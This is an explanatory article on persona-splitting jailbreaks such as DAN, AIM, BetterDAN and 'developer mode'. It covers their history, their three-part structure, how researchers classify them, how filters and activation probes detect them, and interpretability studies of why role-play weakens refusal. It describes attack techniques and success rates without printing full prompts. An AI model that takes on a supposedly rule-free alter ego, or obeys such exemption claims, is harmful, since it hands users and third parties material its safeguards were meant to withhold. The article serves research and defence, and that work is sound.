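# Persona-splitting jailbreaks and how filters detect them

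## Refusals, jailbreaks and filters in language models

A persona-splitting jailbreak is a prompt that asks an AI chatbot to speak both as its usual self and as an alter ego that supposedly has no rules. The writer hopes the alter ego will answer a question the chatbot would normally refuse. Such prompts have circulated on public forums since December 2022. Companies that run chatbots try to catch them with filters, which are programs that check text for signs of an attack. How well a filter works depends a good deal on how the chatbot takes in text and what makes it refuse.

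### One text, several speakers

A large language model continues text by repeatedly producing a likely next token. Tokens are words or pieces of words, represented as whole numbers. Chatbot users see an exchange of messages, and Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a developers' guide from a company that distributes openly available models, explains how those messages become a sequence of tokens. The software stores the conversation as a list in which every message has a role. The system message (or system prompt) holds the operator's standing directions, user messages come from the person typing, and assistant messages are the model's earlier answers. Before each new answer, the software joins the list into one sequence, with markers showing who is speaking, and usually adds a final marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model answers by continuing that sequence.

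In the guide's worked example, the system message asks for a friendly chatbot that talks like a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The model answers in pirate dialect that a human can't eat any. The pirate is a persona (a character that a prompt asks the model to speak as), and a legitimate one. If the developer forgets the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

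*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the order of authority that developers intend. The system prompt should outrank the user, and the model should treat text from outside tools, such as a web page, as information, never as instructions. But the model has to learn this order in training, because the input format does not enforce it. Simon Willison, a software developer, made this point in *Delimiters won't save you from prompt injection* (2023), noting that any difference between instructions and user input ends up flattened into the same list of integers.

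### How a model learns to refuse

In pre-training, the first of two main training phases, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, including books, articles, code and forum posts. To do that well, it needs some understanding of the people in the text. For example, suppose a story is about a man whose ex-colleague wants his recommendation for a job that the man secretly wants too. To continue it, the model has to represent what each of them knows and wants. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a pre-trained model to an author with a very large cast of characters. Such a model can already serve as a crude assistant if it is given a transcript of a user talking to a helpful assistant and writes the assistant's next line. Askell and colleagues did roughly this in 2021, placing fourteen sample conversations before the real one.

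Post-training turns the crude assistant into a product. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) lists the usual methods: further training on selected conversations; reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's ratings of answers determine what the training rewards; and training against a written specification of how the model should behave. Developers make helpful and accurate answers more likely and harmful ones less likely. Through this process, the model also learns to decline some requests. These refusals come from a tendency in the model's predictions, not from a separate table of rules.

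Models that haven't learned to refuse can answer forbidden questions without a jailbreak. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) put forbidden questions to six models of that year. When the questions were asked without a jailbreak, the models trained with RLHF resisted to some degree, but Dolly, an early open model, gave the forbidden answer about 86% of the time.

The "assistant" that refuses requests is itself a trained role. Researchers who study training often use "persona" to mean more than a character requested in a prompt. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines it as the traits, values and style that persist across everything one speaker writes, and sets out the hypothesis that post-training assembles the assistant from fragments of many such speakers. There is decent evidence for some version of this. *The Assistant Axis* identifies a pattern in a model's internal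 numbers that tracks how assistant-like its current character is. Marks and colleagues point out that the same pattern exists before post-training, where it seems to represent helpful, professional humans. *Story Imprinting* (2026) addresses the question indirectly. Researchers trained a model only on third-person stories about human characters, with no direct evidence about what the assistant is like, and the assistant still picked up habits from the characters it resembled, including, in one case, talking about crows.

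Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour the character explains. They acknowledge, for example, that some meaningless strings of symbols can make a model comply with harmful requests. It is hard to see how such a string relates to personality, but they guess that it corrupts the model's performance of the role. Still, *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) counts refusal among the tendencies that post-training installs along with the default character, and models sometimes slip out of that character. *The Assistant Axis* reports that Llama 3.3 70B drifted steadily away from the assistant over successive turns of a conversation with a simulated user in emotional distress, although nobody had asked for a new persona.

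### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer a request that its safety training would otherwise make it refuse. The word predates chatbots. Deutschlandfunk, the German public broadcaster, traces its popularity to Apple's mobile devices, whose owners removed the manufacturer's restrictions to install software from outside Apple's store. In the same piece, the technology journalist Eva Wolfangel says that every chatbot built so far has been jailbroken. Her statement is a summary, not a measurement, but it fits the work that Ye and colleagues survey, in which human testers routinely reach success rates near 100% against models with almost perfect benchmark scores.

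People often use "jailbreak" interchangeably with "prompt injection", a term Willison coined in 2022. He tried to separate the two in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (2024). A jailbreak targets the model's safety training, while prompt injection targets an application built on the model. Prompt injection works because the application puts untrusted text in the same sequence as the developer's trusted instructions. His usual example is an assistant that can read and send its owner's email. A stranger emails an order to find the latest sales figures and forward them, and the assistant, which was only supposed to read the message, carries out the order.

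This can happen by accident. Willison's documentation for one of his programs included a sample command asking a model to pretend to be a witty gerbil. Another developer built a demonstration chatbot that looked up passages in that documentation before answering. When someone asked it about the meaning of life, the search returned the gerbil passage as the closest match, and the chatbot replied as a gerbil. The instruction was harmless, so safety training gave the model no reason to refuse it.

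Many operators put safety rules in the system prompt. A user who talks the model out of those rules is overriding trusted text with untrusted text, and Willison accepts that jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap there. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies jailbreaking as direct prompt injection, which Willison called a misclassification. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as prompt injection only when the user's message imitates a speaker of higher rank. For filters, the practical difference is who the attacker is. In a jailbreak, such as persona splitting typed into a chat, the user works against the model's rules and wants to read the answer, while in prompt injection a third party plants instructions in outside data to make the model act against its user's interests. A detector trained on one can easily miss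 the other, since an injected order to forward sales figures can look like an ordinary office request.

### Where a detector can sit

An input filter checks the prompt before the language model answers. It may be rule-based, looking for listed strings or patterns, or it may be a trained classifier, a model that has learned from labelled examples to score text as an attack or harmless. Both types can use the attacker's wording, including any alter ego the prompt sets up, but they must classify the prompt without evidence of whether the language model would comply.

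An output filter checks the model's answer before the user sees it. Dangerous instructions are dangerous no matter which character gives them, so the filter can largely ignore the story around the request. The drawback is that the model has already written the text, so the operator must either hold the answer back until the check is done or interrupt it midway.

A detector can also use the model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes for every token at each of its layers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that converts a weighted combination of those numbers into a probability. Ye and colleagues built probes to find out which role a model treats as the source of a text. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the markers for five roles: system, user, assistant, tool output and the model's private reasoning. Because the content was the same for every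 role, the probe could learn only how the markers affected the activations. For a token *t* with activations *h*ₜ, the probe gives, for instance, P(reasoning | *h*ₜ), the probability that the model represents that token as its own reasoning.

Researchers tried the probes on a short conversation about gardening with the open model gpt-oss-20b. Tokens from the model's reasoning scored 85% on average, against 3% for the user's words and 5% for the assistant's replies. The reasoning still scored 83% when the researchers deleted all the markers, and 85% when they wrapped the entire conversation in user markers. The model evidently identifies the speaker by the style of the text, even where a marker contradicts it.

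A probe reading is available before the model starts writing its answer. In 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent leak a file through prompt injection, the success rate rose from 2% among the attempts with the lowest probe readings to 70% among those with the highest. These were injections rather than persona splits, so the figures show only that activations can carry a warning of this general kind. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* cites a more relevant 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that a single direction in a model's activations mediates refusal. An operator could therefore, in principle, monitor the state that a jailbreak tries to change. This requires access to the model's internals, which the company running the model has but outside customers usually lack.

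### Four measures

Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model gives the forbidden answer. It measures the model and any filters around it together, while recall, false positive rate and precision measure the filter alone. To illustrate these three with invented numbers, suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 prompts in a day, including 100 jailbreaks, and an input filter sorts them as follows.

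| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless prompts | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of real attacks that the filter catches, here 90/100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags, 198/9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are real attacks, 90/288, or about 31%. So even with good recall and a low false positive rate, more than two thirds of the texts the filter flags are harmless, because harmless texts are so much more common than attacks. On a test set that is half attacks, the same filter would have a precision of 98%. A precision figure therefore means little without the share of attacks in the test set.

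The table is not enough to calculate the attack success rate, because the model may refuse some of the ten jailbreaks that got past the filter. If it answers six, the rate is 6/100, or 6%.

Published attack success rates also need careful interpretation. Shen and colleagues found that the most effective prompts of 2023 reached a rate of 0.95 on ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-4, and that three external safeguards lowered the rate by 0.091, 0.030 and 0.019. But their forbidden questions covered 13 areas of OpenAI's usage policy, and political lobbying had the highest average across the six models, at 0.855, so the overall averages don't show how often the prompts would elicit something like a bomb recipe.

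Newer models do far better against familiar attacks. Ye and colleagues, using figures from OpenAI's documentation, report success rates of 0 to 4% for standard jailbreaks on six OpenAI models from 2025. Their new attack, which was presumably absent from the models' training data, succeeded 17 to 52% of the time on the three GPT-5 models and more than 80% of the time on the other three. A low attack success rate is therefore good evidence that a model resists the tested attacks, but rather weak evidence that it will resist a new one.

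### "Do Anything Now"

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, and users began trying to get around its refusals almost at once. Within weeks, the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT had a prompt called DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". *Breaking ChatGPT* (Getahun, 2023), a report for Business Insider, describes DAN as an alter ego that ChatGPT could assume in order to ignore OpenAI's rules. Getahun credits the Reddit user u/walkerspider, an electrical engineering student, who told her that the prompt he posted that December had taken him about an hour and a half of testing. Know Your Meme, a reference site for internet culture, agrees on the forum and month but dates the first guide to 15 December and names a different user, u/Seabout.

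u/walkerspider said he wanted a neutral version of ChatGPT that ignored the preset restrictions, some of which he thought blocked harmless material. He said he was not seeking harmful content, while other people on the forum were building deliberately "evil" versions. The character's answers varied. It claimed, comically, to have access to human thoughts, but it also offered to consider the "context" of Hitler's atrocities.

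Other users soon wrote their own numbered versions. David Blunk, who made DAN 3.0, told Getahun that breaking the rules had a "fun side", especially for people interested in computer security. By February 2023 a user called u/SessionGloomy had added a points system under which the character would "die" if it went back to acting like ordinary ChatGPT. OpenAI adjusted its guardrails as the prompts spread, and Sean McGregor, founder of the Responsible AI Collaborative, told Getahun that the jailbreakers were in effect helping the company find weaknesses in its guardrails. A separate forum devoted to jailbreaking ChatGPT gained 12,800 members in six months, according to Shen and colleagues. Their study, which takes its title from DAN's full name, used prompts gathered from that forum and elsewhere.

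## What counts as persona splitting

"Persona splitting" is not a standard term. People who collect or study these attacks use names such as DAN prompts, "opposite" prompts, "virtual AI" modes, developer mode and, more recently, split mode. Some of these names refer to a specific prompt and its copies, and others to a general idea. They also overlap, since a DAN prompt may also be an opposite prompt, and a prompt's writer may give developer mode its own personality.

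Researchers also use broader terms, which cover more or less any character who would help with harm. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) uses "persona jailbreaks" for attacks that change the model's understanding of the assistant's personality and constraints. *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* (Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues, 2023) describes steering a model towards a personality willing to comply with harmful instructions. *The Assistant Axis* uses "persona-based jailbreaks" and gives the example of a prompt that tells Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, to play an information broker who facilitates insider trading. Persona splitting is narrower, because the prompt's writer also claims that the character is free of the model's rules.

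The wider class of persona jailbreaks seems to correspond to something inside models. Researchers can break a model's activations down into separate features, and *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* examines one that responds strongly to persona jailbreaks. The feature responds more strongly to a randomly chosen persona jailbreak than to a randomly chosen jailbreak of another kind about 93% of the time. That figure depends partly on how OpenAI's o3-mini classified the prompts, and it doesn't show whether persona splitting differs from other persona jailbreaks.

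### The three parts

A persona-splitting prompt gives the model a second identity, purports to exempt that identity from the model's rules, and assigns it some or all of the output. This second identity, or alter ego, can be a named character, a fictional AI model or a supposed mode of the chatbot. It might speak in every answer from then on or only in one of two labelled answers.

All three are necessary. Without the exemption claim, the prompt is ordinary role-play, like a system message that asks a chatbot to talk like a pirate. A prompt without the second identity may still be a jailbreak, but of a different kind. Shen and colleagues found a group of prompts, which they named "Exception", that claim the conversation is exempt from the AI's usual ethical protocols. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) describes another kind, called refusal suppression, which makes the model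 answer under language constraints, such as avoiding certain words.

The output rule is easy to overlook. Someone who asks a chatbot what DAN was will probably name the character and repeat the claim that it has no rules. But they want the ordinary assistant to answer, and they aren't asking DAN to speak. The same is true of a journalist who pastes in an article about jailbreaks and asks for a summary.

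*Don't Listen To Me* (2024), a study of jailbreak prompts from public forums, uses *p* for the reusable prompt and *q* for the question, which an attacker can change each time. The model receives *p* + *q*. The definition of persona splitting concerns only *p*, so people can split a persona without attempting a jailbreak in the strict sense, by asking the alter ego a harmless question. At least some early users of DAN said they were doing this.

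*GUARD* (2025) breaks well-known jailbreak prompts down into eight characteristics. Three match the parts above fairly closely: introducing and naming the character, denying its limitations, and imposing a format on the response. Others, such as examples of what the character can do and reminders of its abilities, are common but optional.

Pressure to stay in character is another common addition. In the prompt that Shen and colleagues take as most typical of the DAN family, the user promises to point out any lapse so that the model can correct it. The prompt also includes a points system like u/SessionGloomy's, with a penalty for each refusal. Other writers order the alter ego to invent an answer when it doesn't know one, or forbid it to mention that something is illegal. These additions may make a prompt more effective and certainly make it easier to recognise, but persona splitting doesn't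 require any of them.

### Variants

In the simplest variant, the alter ego replaces the assistant. AIM ("Always Intelligent and Machiavellian") and the original DAN both worked this way. According to *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, the AIM prompt sets up a conversation between AIM and Niccolò Machiavelli and has the model answer as AIM. In November 2023, the prompt had the most votes on Jailbreak Chat, a website where users rated jailbreak prompts.

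Replacement counts as splitting because the assistant remains in the prompt, even though only the new character is supposed to talk. The typical DAN prompt defines its character by contrast with ChatGPT, listing things that DAN can do and ChatGPT can't. Its instructions about lapses make sense only if the assistant might return, so the two identities could take turns. A prompt that never mentioned the assistant or its rules would be a weaker case of splitting, and it would probably lack an exemption claim too.

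In another variant, the dual-answer format, both identities answer. BetterDAN, one of the two main examples in *GUARD*, asks for two labelled answers to each question, one as ChatGPT would normally give it and one from BetterDAN. A reply can contain both a refusal and the forbidden information, so anyone measuring attack success has to read both answers.

Some prompts also require the alter ego to contradict the assistant. BetterDAN is one of these, since its prompt tells the alter ego to insult ChatGPT's answer in foul language. A side-by-side alter ego could in principle agree with the assistant or just add detail, but a contradicting one has to base its answer on what the assistant says. Shen and colleagues scored replies with Google's Perspective, a tool that rates how toxic a text is, and found that more than 13% of replies to contradiction prompts counted as toxic, compared with 0.01%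 for the basic DAN family. They attribute this to the demand that the alter ego denigrate ChatGPT's replies.

Finally, the alter ego can be a mode of the same model. "Dev Mode v2", which ranked second on Jailbreak Chat when AIM ranked first, has the model simulate ChatGPT with a "Developer Mode" that allows unrestricted content. The prompt may not give this second identity a name or life story, but it still counts as persona splitting because the writer describes a version of the assistant that behaves differently, says that the usual policies don't bind it, and asks for its answers.

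The mode variant was written for ChatGPT but has also worked on other models. *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Split Mode" Response Requests* is a public notice from 0DIN, a programme that Mozilla founded in 2024 to reward people who report weaknesses in AI models. It describes a prompt that asks the model to simulate ChatGPT's developer mode and give two responses, one normal and one in that mode. The prompt also includes a story about when the mode was available. It affected at least Llama 3.3, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Grok 2. None of these is ChatGPT, so an exemption claim evidently doesn't have to be plausible for the model that receives it.

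0DIN published the notice in January 2026 and dates the disclosure to June 2025. It rates the severity as low but the social impact as "significant risk". It reserves the full prompts for its customers, so outsiders can't easily repeat the result. The notice is decent evidence that a dual-answer mode prompt could still work on several models from 2024 and early 2025, but it provides no evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

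### The prompts people shared in 2023

The best source on how common the variants were is Shen and colleagues' collection of prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023. They gathered 15,140 prompts from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six servers on the chat platform Discord, three websites and two open datasets. Of these, 1,405 (about 9%) were jailbreak prompts. The researchers mostly counted a prompt as a jailbreak if users had tagged it as one or posted it on a forum devoted to jailbreaking. Three people then independently labelled a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly.

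Most contributors were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreak prompts, 632 did so only once, while 28 kept revising and sharing prompts for more than 100 days. One Discord user produced 36 jailbreak prompts in about eight months, moving from GPT-3.5 to newer models as they came out.

To sort the prompts, the researchers measured the edit distance between every pair. Edit distance (or Levenshtein distance) is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Changing "mode" into "model" takes one insertion, so the distance is 1. They converted the distances into similarity scores, linked any two prompts that scored above 0.5, and used an algorithm to find groups of prompts with many links to each other and few to prompts outside the group.

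This produced 131 clusters. Most were small. A typical small cluster involved two accounts and lasted 42 days, though its prompts worked nearly as well on average as the popular ones. Only 11 clusters had nine or more prompts. On average, these spread across seven sources and 24 accounts and lasted 208 days.

The "Basic" cluster contains the original DAN and its close variants. Its prompts turn ChatGPT into another character and repeatedly say that the character needn't follow the rules, so all three parts are easy to find. It is the earliest of the large clusters and the most widely spread, and its first prompt in the collection dates from 8 January 2023. The collection has no r/ChatGPT material from before February, so it misses DAN's first weeks there. The cluster stopped spreading after October 2023, possibly because OpenAI kept patching against it.

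Prompts in the "Advanced" cluster add several techniques and are more than twice as long on average. Many use the developer-mode variant. They also tell the model to ignore its earlier instructions, state that its knowledge stops in 2021, and require it to make up an answer if it doesn't have one. They still include the exemption claim, but whether the added techniques work doesn't depend on an alter ego.

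The "Opposite" cluster is the clearest case of splitting. Its prompts introduce two roles, one that gives normal responses and another that consistently opposes them.

Other large clusters combine the same elements with different ones. "Virtualization" prompts describe a fictional world and place the attack inside it. "Guidelines" prompts replace the developer's instructions with new ones, which can be done without a second identity, and "Toxic" prompts require profanity in every sentence. Whether a prompt in these groups splits the persona depends on its text.

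Edit distance compares characters, so the 131 clusters group prompts that people copied and altered, and don't correspond to 131 methods. Two writers who independently invented an alter ego with no rules, but described it in different words, would end up in different clusters. For the same reason, nobody can work out from the cluster sizes how many of the 1,405 prompts split a persona. Someone would have to read the prompts for structure to count them.

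### Where the taxonomies put it

Several groups have classified jailbreak prompts, and they disagree about where persona splitting belongs. In *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) sorted 78 prompts from Jailbreak Chat into ten patterns of three types. "Pretending" changes the setting of the conversation, but the user still wants the same answer. "Attention shifting" turns the request into a different task, such as translation or running a program. "Privilege escalation" tries to break the restrictions directly by invoking a superior model, an administrator's mode or a supposedly jailbroken model.

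Persona splitting falls under two of these types. The character is a form of pretending called character role play, while the exemption claim often counts as privilege escalation. Liu and colleagues let one prompt have several patterns, so it can fall under both types. Of the 78 prompts, 76 involve pretending and 14 involve privilege escalation, and nearly all of those 14 involve both. But 76 isn't a count of persona splitting, because pretending also includes posing as a researcher running an experiment.

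*Don't Listen To Me* comes closer to a count. It sorts 448 prompts and places 218 of them (49%) in a category it calls "Virtual AI Simulation", for prompts that ask the model to simulate another AI. The simulated AI may be a more privileged version of the model ("superior"), one that behaves in the opposite way ("opposite"), or a different fictional system ("alternate"). Another 141 prompts are in a separate category for role play, which covers defined characters and imagined scenarios.

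The 49% is probably too high an estimate of how often people attacked this way. The researchers deliberately kept every version of well-known prompts such as DAN and dropped prompts with negative votes, so a popular prompt that users often revised is counted many times. The case for separating the two categories rests on their content, because their results differ little. On GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2, the average success rate was 27% for virtual AI prompts and 24% for role play, with wide variation within each category.

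*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) adopts the virtual AI category and its three kinds but moves it under role play, within a family of impersonation attacks and fictional scenarios. It classifies developer mode as privilege escalation, along with telling a model that someone has already freed it from its constraints. It treats DAN as a composite of fictional framing and "goal-conflicting" attacks, which give the model aims that clash with its safety training.

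Giarrusso and colleagues' data come from 48 students at Sapienza University of Rome, who spent two hours each attacking Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. Virtual AI was popular there too, with 240 uses in combination with other techniques across the 1,364 resulting conversations. DAN prompts succeeded in 7 of 22 conversations (32%), compared with 185 of 1,364 (14%) overall, but 22 attempts on one small model are limited evidence. The researchers also used their taxonomy to help GPT-5 detect attacks, with some improvement.

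Companies that sell filters have their own categories. Microsoft's documentation for Prompt Shields, a service that checks prompts for attacks, describes one class for attempts to change the system's rules, which includes requests for a new, unrestricted assistant. A separate role-play class includes prompts that tell the assistant to act as another "system persona" without the existing limitations. A DAN prompt fits both classes. 0DIN tags the split-mode prompt as fictionalizing, role-playing, DAN and claiming authority.

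The disagreement is mostly about whether to classify the prompt by its alter ego, which suggests role play, or by its exemption claim, which suggests privilege escalation. This affects comparisons of detection rates, because a rate for "role-play attacks" may include developer mode in one study and exclude it in another. The rate may also include prompts that ask the model to play a villain but never mention its rules.

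### Hard cases

The table applies the definition to some requests that resemble persona splitting. None of them has all three parts.

| Request | Second identity | Exemption claim | Output assigned to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novelist's dialogue between conscience and temptation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Debate practice, with arguments for both sides | Barely: two positions | No | Yes |
| A villain in a game | Yes | No | Yes |
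| An over-cautious alter ego beside the assistant | Yes | No: it has stricter rules | Yes |
| A detailed criminal character, with no mention of the model's rules | Yes | No | Yes |
| Payload splitting | No | No | No |

Most of these cases depend on the exemption claim, which concerns the rules that the model itself follows. The usual difficulty is deciding whether the writer means those rules or rules inside the story. A game's villain may break every law of his kingdom, and a novel may give temptation a voice that urges a character to steal. The model can write both parts while keeping to its own rules, for example by having the villain boast about a poison without giving a working recipe.

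The AIM prompt describes both a fictional character and how the model will behave. *GUARD* quotes it as calling AIM "completely immoral", which by itself would make him a villain. The prompt also says that AIM answers any request, which is a claim about what the model will do for the user. Some wording is ambiguous without the rest of the prompt. For example, "This character follows no rules" could describe either an outlaw or a chatbot without safeguards.

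Debate practice is an easier case. A user who asks the model to argue for a proposition and then against it, perhaps as two imaginary speakers, is not splitting its persona, because both speakers follow the same rules and the model would write either speech on its own. This is true even though the labels and the contradiction can make the layout look very much like a dual-answer format. If the user added that the second speaker may ignore the chatbot's policies, the prompt would be persona splitting even if the topic were school uniforms.

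The alter ego can also be more cautious than the main persona. Someone might ask for a normal answer followed by a nervous safety officer's comments, as a joke or as a useful check. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes training an "honest persona" into a model to review the main model's output and catch misbehaviour. This gives the model a second identity with its own share of the output. In 30 attempts to jailbreak only the main model, some of them using DAN, the honest persona never passed a harmful answer as acceptable. It was less robust when attacked directly, and an automated tool needed four attempts on average to find an attack that worked.

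The detailed criminal character is the most awkward case because it can be a real attack, yet by the definition used here it is a persona jailbreak without persona splitting. *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde* (Collu, Janssen-Groesbeek and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this approach with DAN. A DAN prompt explicitly tells the model to ignore its constraints, while the paper's method has the model play a person with a full biography and bad character traits, and the model gives harmful answers by staying in character.

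The definition requires an exemption claim because, without that requirement, it would cover every villain in fiction, and no reader or filter could tell attacks from stories by their structure. One could object that the definition is too narrow, since it excludes successful alter-ego attacks that omit the claim. Collu and colleagues think this omission makes their prompts harder to detect.

Payload splitting has little in common with persona splitting apart from the name. The attacker breaks a forbidden request into harmless-looking fragments and asks the model, as a single speaker, to put them back together. Giarrusso and colleagues therefore place it in a different family, among attacks that overload the model or divert its attention. Their taxonomy also has an entry called "Antagonistic Entities Split", whose example asks for two entities that take turns, one on a forbidden topic and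 one on something else. This divides the output between two speakers, but the example doesn't exempt either of them from the model's rules, so it falls outside the definition.

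## Why a second persona can change a model's answer

Telling a chatbot that it is now someone else doesn't change the model, but it may then answer a question it would normally refuse. Researchers have proposed several explanations. These mostly describe the same event at different levels, from the aims of training down to individual layers of the model, so more than one can be true. Many of the experiments used personas without an exemption claim, so applying their results to persona splitting is partly inference.

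### Competing objectives

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives an early explanation. A chatbot's training has at least three aims, which usually agree: predicting text, following instructions and being safe. A jailbreak makes these aims conflict by creating a situation in which the first two kinds of training heavily penalise refusal.

Their simplest example is prefix injection, in which the user asks the model to begin its answer with a particular cheerful phrase. Training discourages models from refusing harmless instructions, so the model writes the phrase. This opening makes a refusal much less likely, because text that begins with enthusiastic agreement rarely continues with a refusal.

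To check that the phrase mattered, Wei and colleagues replaced it with a plain greeting, and GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful information. They ran a similar check on refusal suppression, which forbids the model from using common refusal language. When they inverted the rules so that the prompt invited apologies, GPT-4 gave no forbidden answers on their test set.

They explain DAN in the same way. The prompt exploits instruction following by giving many directions for playing the character, and it exploits text prediction by requiring each answer to open with the character's name. In a transcript, the words after a character's name are usually in that character's voice, and the prompt has already described what DAN is like. This explanation is plausible, but it has less support for DAN because the checks just described were on the two simpler techniques.

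The explanation also doesn't predict which objective a model will follow. A blunt request for a bomb recipe is an instruction too, but models refuse it. Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger wouldn't solve the problem, because the conflict lies in what the training optimises. Still, OpenAI's 2025 models resist standard jailbreaks almost every time. Presumably the conflict still exists in those models, but further training has made them more likely to refuse prompts that resemble known attacks.

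Wei and colleagues' other explanation is mismatched generalisation. Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in a form it never learned to refuse. Their main example is a request in an encoding that GPT-4 could read. An elaborate fictional setup might work similarly if safety training included few like it.

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) restates both ideas and adds the hypothesis that a model that resists several techniques separately may fail when one prompt combines them, because safety training didn't cover the combination. Persona-splitting prompts combine techniques almost by definition, so it matters how much each one contributes.

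### Recognising harm and refusing it

Evidence from Chowdhury, Chang and Li's *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) suggests that role-play can work even when the model still registers the request as harmful. They studied four open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B. For each harmful request from two standard test sets, they wrote a harmless counterpart on the same topic and in the same format. They then put both versions into four role-play "wrappers", with settings such as a military briefing or a historical case study.

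Each model refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the plain harmful requests, depending on the test set. With role-play, the average refusal rate across wrappers fell to between 0% and 10.4%. Some of this drop may be due to a difference in system messages, because for every model except Gemma, the plain prompts had a short system message that the wrapped prompts lacked.

The researchers then compared activations at two points in the prompt. One was the request itself, and the other was the handful of marker tokens that open the assistant's turn, the last thing the model processes before it answers. At each point, they subtracted the average activations for harmless requests from those for harmful ones. Call this difference *r* for plain prompts and *d* for wrapped prompts. Their score is

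⟨*d*, *r*⟩ / ‖*r*‖²

A score of 1 means that the difference between harmful and harmless is as strong along the same direction under role-play as without it, and a score of 0 means that role-play leaves no difference along that direction.

On one test set, the later layers of three models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones at the request, but much less of that distinction was present where the answer began. For requests that the models refused when asked plainly but not when wrapped in role-play, the score for this distinction fell from 0.75 to 0.80 at the request to 0.09 to 0.14 at the start of the answer. When the models kept refusing despite the role-play, the score at the start of the answer was higher, at 0.26 to 0.30.

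Chowdhury and colleagues call this "safety-relay attenuation", but they don't claim to have found the mechanism that carries the signal from one point to the other. The two points also differ in what comes before them, so the tokens at the start of the answer can reflect instructions that come after the request, while the request tokens can't.

They got stronger evidence by editing the activations. When they added the missing difference back at the start of the answer, the model refused every time under some settings. When they removed it from plain prompts, the model stopped refusing up to 96.8% of the time. They calculated the edits and measured their effects on the same requests, so both figures are exploratory. Later tests used fixed settings and a separate set of requests, although most of those requests had appeared in earlier analyses. In one of these tests, changing the output of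 just three attention heads (components that move information between tokens) in Llama-3.1-8B reduced harmful answers by 56 percentage points.

However, editing the activations to undo the effect of the fictional scenario raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. The edited activations clearly affect refusal, but they don't separate harmful from harmless requests very well.

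### What the persona contributes

Chowdhury and colleagues also divided the wrappers into three parts. The persona gave the model a professional role and an assignment, the scenario placed the request in a story, and the suffix set the task, the rules and the form of the answer. They tested all eight combinations, this time with the same system message throughout. The table gives averages for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5. The remaining answers were neither harmful nor refusals.

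| Parts around the request | Harmful answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Suffix | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and suffix | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and suffix | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

A persona by itself raised the rate of harmful answers by only about 4 percentage points. Adding one to a prompt that already had a scenario raised the rate by 31 points, compared with 25 for a prompt with a suffix and 14 for a prompt with both. This fits the hypothesis about combinations, and it means that a persona's effect depends on what it is combined with.

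These personas were colonels and analysts, and the prompts didn't contrast them with an assistant bound by rules. In one wrapper, the suffix described the exercise as free of real-world rules, which was the closest the prompts came to claiming an exemption. A persona-splitting prompt does something similar when it exempts the alter ego from the rules and tells it how to answer. If the results carry over to such prompts, the exemption and instructions may matter more than the character's name or biography, but the experiment didn't test this. Language models also did most of the scoring, and the researchers report no representative human check of the final labels.

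### Persona and refusal as separate directions

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) tested a DAN-based role-play prompt, an attack closer to persona splitting. Its main model was Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model, which carries information forward in a continually updated state. The transformers behind most chatbots instead use attention to draw on earlier tokens.

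The refusal direction is the model's average activation on harmful prompts minus its average on harmless ones. The persona direction is the change in activations when role-play text is added to a harmful prompt. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine between these two was −0.30, so adding the persona moved the activations slightly against the refusal direction but mostly at right angles to it.

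The researchers could therefore strengthen refusal, suppress the persona, or do both. For an activation *y*, with *r* and *p* as the refusal and persona directions, the combined change is roughly

*y* + α*r* − β⟨*y*, *p*⟩*p*

where α and β set the strength of each part. They also tried this on Mistral-7B, a transformer, against a stronger prompt modelled on AIM. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

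| Change to the activations | Falcon-Mamba-7B, DAN-style prompt | Mistral-7B, AIM-style prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 97.0% |
| Suppress persona only | 79.5% | 96.0% |
| Strengthen refusal only | 38.0% | 77.0% |
| Both | 17.5% | 5.0% |

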